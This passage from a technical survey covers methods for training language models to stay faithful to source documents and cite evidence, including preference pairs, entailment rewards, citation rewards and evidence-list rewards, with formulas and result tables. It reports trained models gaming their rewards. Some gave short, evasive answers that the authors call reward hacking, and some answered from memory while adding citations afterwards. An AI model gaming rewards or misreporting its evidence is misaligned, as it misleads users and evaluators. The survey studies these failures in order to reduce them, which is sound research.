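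AlignScore wasn't used in training, but it isn't fully independent of the checkers that were. Both AlignScore and this version of SummaC penalized rewording in Mujahid and colleagues' tests, and SBERTScore rewards similarity to the source by design. A model could have improved its scores on all three just by staying closer to the article's wording. The sources were also short, averaging 313 to 430 words.

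When asked about overall quality rather than facts alone, GPT-4o-mini preferred the summaries from before this training in seven of eight comparisons. Its explanations mentioned that those summaries had more detail. Ye and colleagues say their models leave out some unnecessary details to reduce the risk of error, though a user might have wanted those details.

VERI-DPO also tries to keep the model from learning to say less. Liu, Ni and colleagues discarded pairs of summaries whose claim counts differed by more than six, and their scoring penalized repetition. Their checker is poor at judging individual claims. Only about 29% of its most confident flags were real contradictions, and these flags caught just 18% of all contradictions. But five flags on one summary are stronger evidence than one. If each were independently right 29% of the time, at least one of the five would be right 82% of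 the time. They therefore paired summaries that differed sharply in flags, averaging 0.5 flagged claims in the preferred summary and 4.8 in the other.

To test these choices, they trained three models on each version of the pairs and had GPT-4o count the contradicted claims. With the full method, 7.4% of claims were contradicted. With random pairs the figure was 10.2%, so the improvement came from the checker's verdicts and not from DPO itself. Without the matching and the penalties it was 8.6%, and the summaries were five times as repetitive. The training checker put the full version at 1.3% and the unmatched version at 1.6%, a difference so small that the matching and penalties would have seemed almost useless.

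The same study compared training on preference pairs with plain filtering. Training only on the preferred summaries lowered GPT-4o's count from 11.6% to 10.0%, while training on the pairs lowered it to 6.4%. The rejected summaries evidently carry much of the information.

*TrueBrief* (2026) builds preference pairs without a checker. It deliberately generates the rejected summaries with varying amounts of invented material, so the worse summary in each pair is known from the start. These deliberate errors may not resemble the ones a model makes by itself. Training on preference pairs also penalizes a whole answer for a few bad words. To address this, *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to mark the unfaithful words in summaries, then compared three ways of training a model away from those words. All three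 improved faithfulness, and the most effective was unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the marked words specifically.

### Citations as a training signal

If a model cites the sentences it relied on, a checker can compare each statement with a short passage instead of searching the whole document. The simplest way to use citations in training is to filter answers by how many they contain. In *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), GLM-4 wrote answers about documents of up to 128,000 tokens and then added citations. The researchers discarded any answer in which fewer than 20% of the statements had a citation, because they assumed such answers drew on the model's memory. Training on the filtered set raised a 9-billion-parameter model's citation F1 from 61.2 to 63.6. This measure combines recall, the extent to which the cited text supports the statements, with precision,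 the share of citations that are relevant.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, started from a LongCite model and improved its citations without any outside judge. Their test has two parts. If a citation is necessary, removing the cited sentences from the document should make the model less likely to write the same statement. If it is sufficient, the statement should remain likely when the cited sentences are all the model has. Let $r$ be the statement, $C$ the document, $E$ the cited sentences and $C \setminus E$ the document without them. The two scores are

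$$\text{necessity} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model itself gives the statement. In their sum, the term for the whole document cancels:

$$\text{reward}(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

In the lease example, the statement that the rent in year two is $12,600 depends on clauses 3 and 41. Suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.5 with only those clauses and 0.001 without them. The reward for citing both is then log(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2. With clause 3 alone, the probability might be 0.02, since the model would have to guess the increase. If the probability without clause 3 is also 0.001, the reward for citing only that clause is about 3.0. The reward therefore favours citing both clauses. A checker that reads passages one at a time can't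 do this, because it never considers the two clauses together.

But the reward measures what the model relied on, not whether it read the text correctly. If the model overlooks clause 41 and writes $12,000, it gets a high reward for citing clause 3, because that clause led it to the wrong figure. SelfCite's pairs can't correct this mistake either, because both answers in a pair contain the same statements and differ only in their citations.

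For each statement, the model sampled ten sets of citations and kept the set with the highest reward. This alone raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5, averaged over several long-document tasks. Chuang and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of original and improved citations, using a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. F1 reached 77.9, and 79.1 when the trained model also chose the best of ten. GPT-4o did the grading, so the evaluator was independent of the reward. In LongCite's tests, GPT-4o had agreed with people 75% of the time on whether cited text supports a statement, and 89% of the time on whether a citation is relevant. Answer correctness hardly changed, from 69.6 to 69.8, as the design would suggest.

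The training easily went wrong. The best of ten citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained directly on pairs of the two learned to cite more text. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, its F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5, while the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter original citations, so that length no longer indicated which answer was preferred. F1 then rose to 71.5. Using 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000 undid nearly all of that gain, and citations became longer still.

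On HotpotQA, fine-tuning on the improved citations alone gave an F1 of 68.4, so preference pairs again beat a filter, though by less than in VERI-DPO. When Chuang and colleagues made the worse answer in each pair by randomly shifting correct citations, F1 fell to about 42. They attribute this to the shifts not resembling the model's real mistakes, a concern that also applies to other deliberately created errors.

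Rewarding citations can also make the answers worse. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) scored answers on whether they contained the key facts from a reference list, whether the cited passages supported each sentence, and whether each citation was relevant. An entailment model scored the last two. The team had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 generate several candidates for each next sentence, kept the highest-scoring ones, and trained the model on the best complete answer. The inputs were short, with five retrieved passages per question. The table shows the results on three sets of questions when the team removed some of the rewards. Answer recall is the percentage of reference facts that the answers contained.

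| Rewards used | Answer recall, ASQA | Answer recall, QAMPARI | Answer recall, ELI5 | Citation recall, ASQA | Citation recall, QAMPARI | Citation recall, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2 | 17.5 | 11.9 | 77.7 | 20.6 | 61.3 |
| Citations only | 39.8 | 12.6 | 11.2 | 79.4 | 20.3 | 62.9 |
| Key facts only | 41.3 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 16.0 | 41.1 |

Rewarding only citations reduced answer recall most on QAMPARI, where each answer is a list of names or other items. The lists hardly got shorter, but a smaller share of the items was correct (17.6% compared with 20.7%). The model may have learned to list items that were easy to cite, whether or not they answered the question. Rewarding only the key facts did even more damage to the citations.

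These drops are stronger evidence than the gains. The rewards were the benchmark's own scoring functions, so the entailment model that rewarded the citations also graded them. But the citations-only model lost answer recall, a measure it was never trained on.

Huang, Hu and colleagues also read 30 answers from their best model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning as well. The percentages they report are consistent with 19 citation errors. In 12 of these, the model had misread the passages it cited, usually by distorting the facts of a single passage, which is an error the entailment model was supposed to penalize.

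## Reinforcement learning with a checker as the reward

When a checker supplies the reward during training, the model can produce better-grounded answers that no fixed dataset contains. It can also produce kinds of sentences that the checker wrongly accepts, and the reward will then make such sentences more common.

### An entailment model as the reward

The idea is older than GRPO. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters read each article and its summary, and a KL penalty kept the summarizer close to its starting point. Over a whole summary $y$ of an article $x$, the reward adds up to

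$$r(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For comparison, the team also trained a model the ordinary way after filtering out the 40% of training summaries that the entailment model rejected. Three raters then answered yes-or-no questions about each model's summaries of 100 articles.

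| Model | Accepted by the entailment model | Supported, according to raters | Salient, according to raters | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Trained on filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

Using the entailment model as a reward raised the raters' support score by up to 29 points, compared with four points from using it to filter.

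Roit and colleagues expected more consistent summaries to contain less information, and the summaries did become less specific. In 60 cases where the entailment model's output changed during training, mostly from rejection to acceptance, 27 summaries had lost a detail such as a place or time. Another 13 had become vaguer; in one, astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". Raters still called the shorter summaries more salient, perhaps because many of the lost details had no basis in the article. The loss of detail would matter more to a user who wants a thorough answer about a long report. With α = 0.2, the larger models' summaries hardly got shorter, but those of a model with 220 million parameters ended up half as long as the journalists' summaries.

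The entailment model accepted 95% of the trained model's summaries, while raters accepted 57%. If the 100 rated articles are typical of the full test set, the entailment model must have passed between 50% and 88% of the starting model's summaries that raters rejected, and at least 88% of the trained model's. Training against this checker doubled the share of summaries that people found supported, but the checker missed nearly all the remaining errors, so further training on the same reward had little left to correct.

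Most of the remaining errors were small additions such as names, numbers and job titles, which appeared in 28 of 39 summaries that a majority of raters rejected. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gives his job. The entailment model accepted most of these additions, possibly because it relied on background knowledge instead of the article.

### All-or-nothing rewards on long web texts

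Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on much longer documents. The team, from Peking University and Xiaomi, took 2,000 web texts of about 8,000 to 20,000 tokens and had a language model write a question about each. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its instructions were strict: it had to quote the text for every sentence it called supported, and to mark a sentence unsupported if it found no clear excerpt. The reward was

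$$R = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

where $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 if the judge finds every claim supported and 0 otherwise. The format penalty applies to garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty is 1 for an answer with no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some and 0 for a rich one. A bare answer with no errors therefore earns 0.8, while a rich answer with one unsupported claim earns 0. The team used a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and mixed in shorter questions that gave a small reward for admitting ignorance.

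They tested two models on the public part of FACTS Grounding. The table shows the version of training in which the judge checked only the model's final answer, not its reasoning.

| Model | Fully supported answers | Supported claims | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before | 35.0% | 85.2% | 14.2 |
| MiMo-7B, after | 82.3% | 95.4% | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 47.1% | 83.6% | 8.5 |
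| Qwen3-4B, after | 82.4% | 92.6% | 4.5 |

Unsupported claims in an average MiMo answer fell from about 2.1 to 0.3, but supported claims also fell, from about 12 to 6. By a rough calculation, if each claim had the same independent risk of failing the answer before and after training, shortening alone would have raised MiMo's share of fully supported answers from 35% to about 63%. Shorter answers could therefore account for more than half of the improvement. The scoring also counts a refusal with no claims as fully supported.

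Wang and colleagues describe the short, evasive answers as reward hacking and tried two other ways to discourage them. When they rewarded the model for making as many claims as it had before training, it wrote more but had the lowest accuracy of the versions they compared. When they rewarded it for answers that a judge rated as more informative than the starting model's, the number of claims hardly changed. They suspect that the judge rated the shorter answers higher because the starting model's longer ones contained so many errors. Replacing the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims made little difference.

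The 82% figures come from GPT-OSS-120B, the same judge that supplied the reward. For questions that came without a document, the study used a different grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. On one such test, LongFact, MiMo's share of correct claims rose from 84.7% to 90.5%, and its claims per answer fell from 23.3 to 15.9. So the model also became more careful by a different judge's measure, although this test checks whether claims are true rather than whether a given document supports them.

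### What a reward for correct answers does to grounding

Many training questions have a known answer, so a developer can reward correctness without checking the evidence. In *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model searched medical guidelines and research abstracts, listed claims with citations, and then answered an exam question. The model had first been fine-tuned on well-grounded examples. Rewarding only correct answers then raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of fabricated claims rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. A claim counted as fabricated if it had no citation or if none of its cited passages supported it.

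Chen and colleagues argue that the model had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. To test this, they replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones. The model's accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for a model they had also rewarded for grounding.

The effect also appears when the model is given passages instead of searching for them. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) trained Qwen3 models to reason in numbered steps in *GRACE*. When only the answer was rewarded, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's F1 score on questions that require combining several passages rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but the share of its steps that a judge found faithful to the passages fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. This share also fell by about two points for the 8-billion-parameter model, but rose slightly for the 4-billion-parameter model.

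*EvidenceRL* (2026) found the opposite. Its models read a hospital patient's record and listed five likely heart diagnoses with their reasoning. Rewarding correct diagnoses and proper formatting improved the grounding of all three models in this comparison. The 3-billion-parameter Llama's grounding score rose from 45.3 to 56.4 on a scale from −100 to 100. The task may explain the difference. The patient's record usually supports a correct diagnosis, so a model that diagnoses better also becomes better grounded. In an exam question, the supporting claims can be wrong without changing the chosen answer.

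### Adding the rewards or gating them

The simplest way to reward both correctness and grounding is to add their scores. *EvidenceRL* gives up to one point for format, one for correctness and two for grounding. A biomedical entailment model scores the grounding of each sentence against focused windows of the evidence. A wrong diagnosis with perfect grounding therefore earns more than a correct one that the record contradicts.

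Chen and colleagues instead gave credit for a correct answer only if its evidence passed the check. Their reward is

$$R = a \cdot \mathbb{1}[g > 0] + 0.2\,v + 0.5\,g - 0.1\,c$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $v$ is the share of searches that return relevant text, and $c$ is the number of searches divided by eight, up to a maximum of 1. The grounding score $g$ comes from an entailment model that compares each claim with the passages it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, $g$ is their average. If any claim falls short, $g$ is −0.5 and the first term disappears, which is why this is called a gate.

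Suppose an answer uses two searches, both relevant, and its claims average 0.9 when they all pass. The rewards with and without the gate are then:

| Answer | Evidence | Reward with the gate | Reward without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Every claim passes | 1.625 | 1.625 |
| Wrong | Every claim passes | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Correct | One claim fails | −0.075 | 0.925 |
| Wrong | One claim fails | −0.075 | −0.075 |

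Without the gate, a correct answer with a fabricated claim gets a higher reward than a wrong answer with sound evidence. The gate reverses that order. In the experiment, 4.7% of claims were fabricated with the full reward and 12.8% without the gate, while accuracy stayed at about 75%. Without the gate or the added grounding score, 28.5% were fabricated.

The added score therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and part of the gate's benefit may come simply from giving grounding more weight. In the example without the gate, an answer that fails the check loses 0.7 points, less than the one point a correct answer earns. A heavier weight on the added score, as in *EvidenceRL*, might have much the same effect as a gate, but removing the gate doesn't test that.

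A gate also makes the checker's mistakes more harmful. On 200 labelled pairs, the entailment model missed about 16% of unsupported claims, and about one in eight of its flags was a false alarm. The correct answer in the table would lose 1.7 points from a single false alarm. Correct and wrong answers also get the same reward once a claim fails, so the model can't learn from those answers which choice was right. This is probably less of a problem for a model that already writes well-grounded answers, as this one did after its initial fine-tuning.

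Rewarding grounding did not lower accuracy in *MedAgent-R1*, but it did in *EvidenceRL*. In *EvidenceRL*, the full reward raised the three models' grounding by 12 to 21 points compared with the reward for correctness and format, and lowered their F1 score for diagnoses by about three to five points.

Reinforcement learning also did not always beat training on preference pairs. *EvidenceRL* trained some models with DPO, using pairs chosen only for grounding. For the two Llama models, reinforcement learning gave better grounding and clearly better diagnoses. For the Gemma 3 models, DPO gave better grounding, with a score of 68.9 against 54.0 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 62.5 against 46.2 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The two methods' F1 scores for diagnoses were within two points of each other on the Gemma models. The preferred answers came from whichever model had grounded its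 answer best, so the DPO models could also learn from other models' answers.

### Scoring each step

Pham, Le and Luu rewarded faithful reasoning steps as well as the answer. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter checker on about 30,000 steps labelled by larger models. The checker marked each step as faithful or unfaithful, and they added the share of faithful steps, from 0 to 1, to the answer's F1 score. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, judged the results.

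| Model size | Reward | Answer F1, logic questions | Answer F1, several passages | Faithful steps, Qwen judge | Faithful steps, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| 1.7 billion | Answer | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| 1.7 billion | Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| 4 billion | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3% | 74.3% |
| 4 billion | Answer | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7% | 75.6% |
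| 4 billion | Answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7% | 76.2% |
| 8 billion | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| 8 billion | Answer | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1% | 77.5% |
| 8 billion | Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1% | 79.8% |

The step reward improved every figure in the table over the answer reward alone, but only the smallest model's faithfulness improved much. The 4-billion-parameter model gained one point or less.

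A reward for the answer alone can't catch unfaithful reasoning, because bad reasoning often leads to a correct answer. In *GRACE*'s human-labelled test set, which favours difficult cases, almost half of the chains of reasoning with an unfaithful step still ended in the right answer. In one example, a model answering a question about an airport had to work out which city a football club was from. It relied on its own knowledge that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which none of the passages states, and still named the correct airport.

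The checker scores each step, but training rewards the whole response with the average of those scores. An unfaithful step in an otherwise good response can therefore still become more likely. The average also lets sound steps make up for a bad one, which the threshold in *MedAgent-R1* prevents. Rewarding sentences individually would deal with both problems, at least where the checker is right.

Checking the reasoning can also penalize a model for correcting itself. Pham, Le and Luu describe a model that misreads a legal principle in its first step, notices the mistake in the next and answers correctly. The step reward would still penalize the first step. When Wang and colleagues had a judge check every claim in the model's reasoning as well as its answer, results improved on FACTS Grounding but got worse on LongFact. They suspect the decline occurred because the judge treated tentative ideas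 as final claims. They then had the model summarize its reasoning and checked the summary instead.

### Learning when to refuse

If the documents don't contain the answer, a grounded response is to say so. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models in two stages to answer from retrieved passages and to refuse when the passages weren't enough. A statement containing a reference answer received a reward of 0.5. It gained another 0.5 if its citations supported it, according to an entailment model, and lost 0.5 if they didn't. The first stage used 300 answerable questions. The second used 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and added about one point for a correct refusal and 0.5 for attempting an answerable question.

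Sim and colleagues graded the models with Trust-Score, which averages scores for correct answers, appropriate refusals and good citations. Models trained in both stages scored higher than those trained only in the second in seven of nine comparisons, mostly because they refused more appropriately. The two-stage models also received slightly more training, so the order of the stages may not explain the whole difference.

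On ExpertQA, whose questions were not used in training, Qwen3-8B with reasoning answered 83% of questions before training and 53% afterwards. Its refusal score rose from 43.7 to 60.9 and its citation score from 42.7 to 57.1, but its answer score stayed at about 40. After the second stage alone, it still answered 81% of questions.

The same rewards failed badly on the version of Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning. Before training, it answered at most 4% of questions on the three main test sets. Afterward, it answered all of them, including the unanswerable ones. The first stage may have caused this, since it contains only questions that should be answered. If a model never refuses by the start of the second stage, GRPO has no refusals to compare with its answers, so it can't reinforce refusing.

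Results were also mixed for models that had already learned from GPT-4's answers. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without reasoning improved from 36.5 to 44.6 on ELI5, which asks for long explanations, but fell from 52.6 to 42.8 on QAMPARI's list questions. Sim and colleagues suggest that the strict reward trained models to list only one or two safe items even when the passages supported more. The scoring also requires exact wording, so small formatting differences may explain some of the drop.

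### Independent graders and long inputs

These studies differ in how independent their graders are and in how much text their checkers had to read.

| Study | Text the models worked from | Training checker | Grader of grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roit and colleagues | One news article | Entailment model | Human raters |
| Wang and colleagues | Web texts of 8,000 to 20,000 tokens | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B |
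| *EvidenceRL* | Hospital records and bar exam questions | Biomedical entailment model | The training checker and another entailment model |
| Chen and colleagues | Retrieved passages, cut to 512 tokens for the checker | Medical entailment model | GPT-5.5, with physicians checking a sample |
| Pham, Le and Luu | Median of 128 words for logic and 1,562 for several passages | Small model trained on larger models' labels | Two larger models |
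| Sim and colleagues | Retrieved passages | Entailment model | Trust-Score |

Among the recent studies, *MedAgent-R1* has the best evidence that grounding really improved. GPT-5.5, which took no part in the training, judged the models' claims, and two physicians checked 300 of its verdicts. The physicians found 29.9% of claims unsupported for the model trained only on correct answers and 5.2% for the model trained with the full reward. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had called fabricated, so the percentages don't estimate the overall rates. It contained only claims with citations, which suggests that missing citations don't fully explain the difference. The model trained with the full reward also scored 82.6 out of 100 for how well its claims matched lists of evidence written by physicians, compared with 58.7 for the model trained only on correct answers, so it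 didn't improve by leaving things out.

In *EvidenceRL*, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and grounded rose by 5 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model, when measured with the training checker, but by 1 to 16 points when measured with a general entailment model that had no part in the training. The paper attributes the difference to the entailment model's lack of biomedical training. The trained models may also have partly adapted to the checker that rewarded them, as seemed possible with the hospital summaries in VERI-DPO.

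The graders in *GRACE* are only partly independent of the checker. One grader, Qwen3.5-27B, helped label the data that trained the checker, and another labeller was closely related to the Gemma judge. If these models miss the same errors, the checker probably learned to miss them, and the graders would miss them too. Trust-Score, which Sim and colleagues used, doesn't provide independent confirmation either, because it measures much the same behaviours as their reward.

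No study in the table uses an independent grader to test grounding on long documents. Even Wang and colleagues, who trained on texts of up to 20,000 tokens, tested grounding on FACTS Grounding, whose documents are far shorter on average. Their results don't show whether the trained models stay grounded on documents as long as the training texts.

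## Rewards checked by rule instead of by a judge

A developer can avoid a checker's mistakes by building tasks whose answer or evidence is known in advance. If the developer knows that clauses 3 and 41 of a lease determine the rent in year two, an ordinary program can check whether the model named them. The program takes almost no compute and is as accurate on a 300-page contract as on a single page. But it can score only the part of the output whose correct value is known, so it helps grounding only if training on that part also improves the rest of the answer.

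In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) reward a model for finding the right evidence. They cut each document into numbered passages, and before answering, the model lists the numbers of the passages it relies on. A program then compares this list with a reference list. The reference list comes with the training data, whereas SelfCite had to infer which sentences mattered from the model's own probabilities.

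### Why rewarding only the answer teaches little about evidence

Suppose a question needs four passages, the model picks each of them independently with probability 0.2, and it answers correctly only if it picks all four. Picking the fourth passage affects the reward only when the model also picks the other three, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. In the other 99.2% of attempts, the answer is wrong with or without the fourth passage, so the reward gives no information about whether that passage was needed.

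The learning signal for a passage shrinks by the same factor. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model picks passage $j$, $s_j$ the internal score that raises or lowers that probability, and $\delta$ the extra reward for a correct answer. The expected reward changes with $s_j$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{ans}}]}{\partial s_j} = p_j(1-p_j)\;\delta\;\Pr(\text{the other needed passages are on the list})$$

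With $\delta = 1$ this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.008, or 0.00128. If the model also received one point for each correct passage, regardless of what else it picked, that reward would contribute $p_j(1-p_j)$, or 0.16, which is 125 times as much.

Only 0.16% of answers list all four passages. Chen and colleagues sample eight answers to each question, so nearly 99% of GRPO groups would contain no correct answer, and the model would learn nothing from them.

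The general proof is less strict than this example. It allows partial credit for an incomplete set of passages, and it limits the signal for a passage by the chance that the list includes the other passages that make it useful. This limit loosens quickly as the model improves. When the model lists each passage with probability 0.5, the other three are all on the list 12.5% of the time. If the question needs only two passages, the other one is on the list 20% of the time even at the start.

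The argument has a more basic weakness. The model still has the whole document in its prompt when it writes the answer, so it can use clause 41 without listing it, and a poor list need not prevent a correct answer. The training curves still fit the argument. When the reward covered only the answer, the model's accuracy and the share of reference passages it listed soon stopped rising. Both kept improving when the reward also covered the list.

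### Scoring the list

A reward for recall, the share of needed passages that the model lists, would teach it to list everything. Chen and colleagues therefore combine recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of listed passages that are needed:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

They set β to 2, which gives recall more weight, because one missing passage can ruin an answer while an extra one usually does little harm. The total reward is

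$$r_{\text{ans}} + \eta F_\beta + (1-\eta)\,r_{\text{ans}}F_\beta$$

with η = 0.1. The middle term rewards good evidence even when the answer is wrong, and the last term only when the answer is right. For a document of 64 passages, four of them needed, and an answer reward of 1 or 0, the totals are:

| Passages listed | $F_2$ | Reward if the answer is right | Reward if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
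| The four needed | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| The four needed and four others | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.08 |
| Two of the four | 0.56 | 1.56 | 0.06 |
| All 64 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The rewards in the last column are small, but they matter when all eight answers are wrong. Only the answers' lists differ then, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales those differences up to full size. This is probably why such a small η is enough. Results got worse when Chen and colleagues set η to 0, so that evidence counted only alongside a correct answer, and also when they set it to 1, so that the reward for evidence no longer depended on the answer.

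### Where the reference lists come from

The training set has 46,000 questions about books, scientific papers and program code, in documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. A program cut each document into 64 passages at sentence boundaries and grouped passages with similar meanings. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, read four of these groups separately and wrote three questions for each group, each with an answer and the numbers of the passages needed to reach it. The same model rated every question from 1 to 10, and the team kept the best one per document if it scored at least 9. Before training a model, they removed the questions it could already answer well.

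Only the comparison of lists follows a fixed rule, because a model chose the reference passages. In the paper's sample question, about a novel in which the Americans have died out, the reference list is passages 3, 29, 59 and 61. The paper's explanation of the answer doesn't use passage 3, which mentions the same changes in climate as passage 29. A model that listed only the other three passages would get an $F_2$ of 0.79 instead of 1.

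A worse problem could arise when evidence lies outside the group given to Qwen3-235B. If clauses 3 and 41 of the lease fell into different groups, Qwen3-235B might give the rent in year two as $12,000. Training would then reward the wrong figure and penalize the model being trained for listing the clause that corrects it. Grouping by meaning makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A rating by Qwen3-235B wouldn't catch the mistake if it too were based on only one group.

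### Results and ablations

Chen and colleagues trained three models with and without the reward for the list, then tested them on three benchmarks. RULER-QA has questions that combine several facts scattered through filler text, LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about real documents, and LongReason has artificial multiple-choice problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the inputs are up to 128,000 tokens long.

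| Model | Reward | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8 | 30.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer | 67.8 | 32.4 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer and list | 80.3 | 36.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | None | 65.0 | 33.0 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Answer | 66.9 | 32.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Answer and list | 78.7 | 38.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | None | 75.2 | 40.2 | 73.6 |
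| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | Answer | 73.2 | 39.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | Answer and list | 88.9 | 46.5 | 78.4 |

The abstract of *LongRLVR* reports that the largest model's score on RULER-QA rose from 73.17 to 88.90. The first figure is from the model rewarded for answers alone, which did slightly worse than the untrained model. Compared with the untrained model, training with the full reward gained 13.7 points, which is still large. The list helped all three models on all three tests.

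However, rewarding the list alone is not enough, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained that way improved quickly on LongBench v2 and later got worse. The quality of the questions also mattered. That model scored 38.6 on LongBench v2 when trained on the best-rated questions, 36.6 on the middle-rated ones and 34.8 on the worst-rated. Even the lowest of these scores beat the 32.4 from rewarding answers on the best-rated questions, so the method seems to tolerate a fair amount of error in the reference lists. Removing hard questions instead of easy ones lowered the score to 35.8. Varying the number of passages in each test document from 16 to 128 made little difference.

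### Tests of the argument by other teams

*LoongRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that rewarding only the answer can teach a model to find evidence. Training with this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over five sets of questions about long documents from 48.9 to 72.4. In many of the training tasks, the model had to follow a chain of random codes through the document to find the question it should answer. When ordinary questions replaced these tasks, the average still reached 66.2.

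The choice of questions probably explains why this worked. Wang and colleagues had a larger model try each question eight times and discarded those it always or never got right. They also began with easier tasks, so correct answers were common enough to learn from, unlike in the four-passage example. Three of the five test sets also come from the same collections as the training questions, though scores on the other two rose by 14 and 18 points. The argument in *LongRLVR* therefore holds for questions the model almost never answers correctly, but it doesn't show that rewarding answers fails on long documents in general.

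The same study also compared three ways of scoring answers during training. Accepting an answer if it contains the reference answer, or is contained in it, gave the 72.4. Requiring an exact match gave 69.2, and using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge gave 66.9 (the paper prints 65.2, which doesn't match its scores for the individual sets). The containment rule is easy to fool in principle, since it would accept the single letter "a" when the reference answer is "Japan".

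*MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) also tested a reward for evidence lists and found a much smaller benefit. Adding it to the answer reward raised the three models' scores on LongBench v2 by 1.0 to 1.3 points, compared with 3.8 to 6.7 in *LongRLVR*. Both teams trained Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 33.0 in one study and 36.2 in the other. The size of the benefit evidently depends on details such as the training set and the reward formula, which differed between the studies. *MAVEN* used 9,000 training questions, a third of them from *LongRLVR*, and its formula gave recall no extra weight.

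In a separate test with known evidence, rewarding the list helped the model find more of the needed passages, but it still kept many misleading ones. Gao and Marttinen got better results by letting the model add and remove passages as it worked, and rewarding each change by how much more likely the known answer became under a small frozen model. This raised Llama's score to 36.6. They also removed questions where a single passage provided most of the support, since these give little practice in combining evidence.

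*LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting a document into numbered passages can separate text that belongs together, and that people don't normally ask questions in this format. Its model instead quotes the document as it reasons, with no reference list. A small frozen model scores each quotation by how much easier the quotation is to predict when the question and document are present. On LongBench v2, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 36.2 with this reward and 32.8 with a reward for format and answers alone. But any sentence copied from a document becomes easy to predict once the document is present, whether or not it bears on the question, so the reward probably measures copying more than relevance.

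### Training on short answers and testing on long ones

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents CANOE, a method that comes closer to supported prose than a list of passages does. It trains a model on questions with answers of a few words, and the paper then tests the model's longer answers.

The 10,000 questions are based on facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each fact links two things by a relation, such as Super Mario, country of origin, Japan. GPT-4o wrote a short passage and a question around each fact, and the answer came from the database. Some questions require a chain of up to four facts, and some add passages about other facts. In others, a false answer replaces the true one throughout the passage, so a model that answers from memory gets them wrong.

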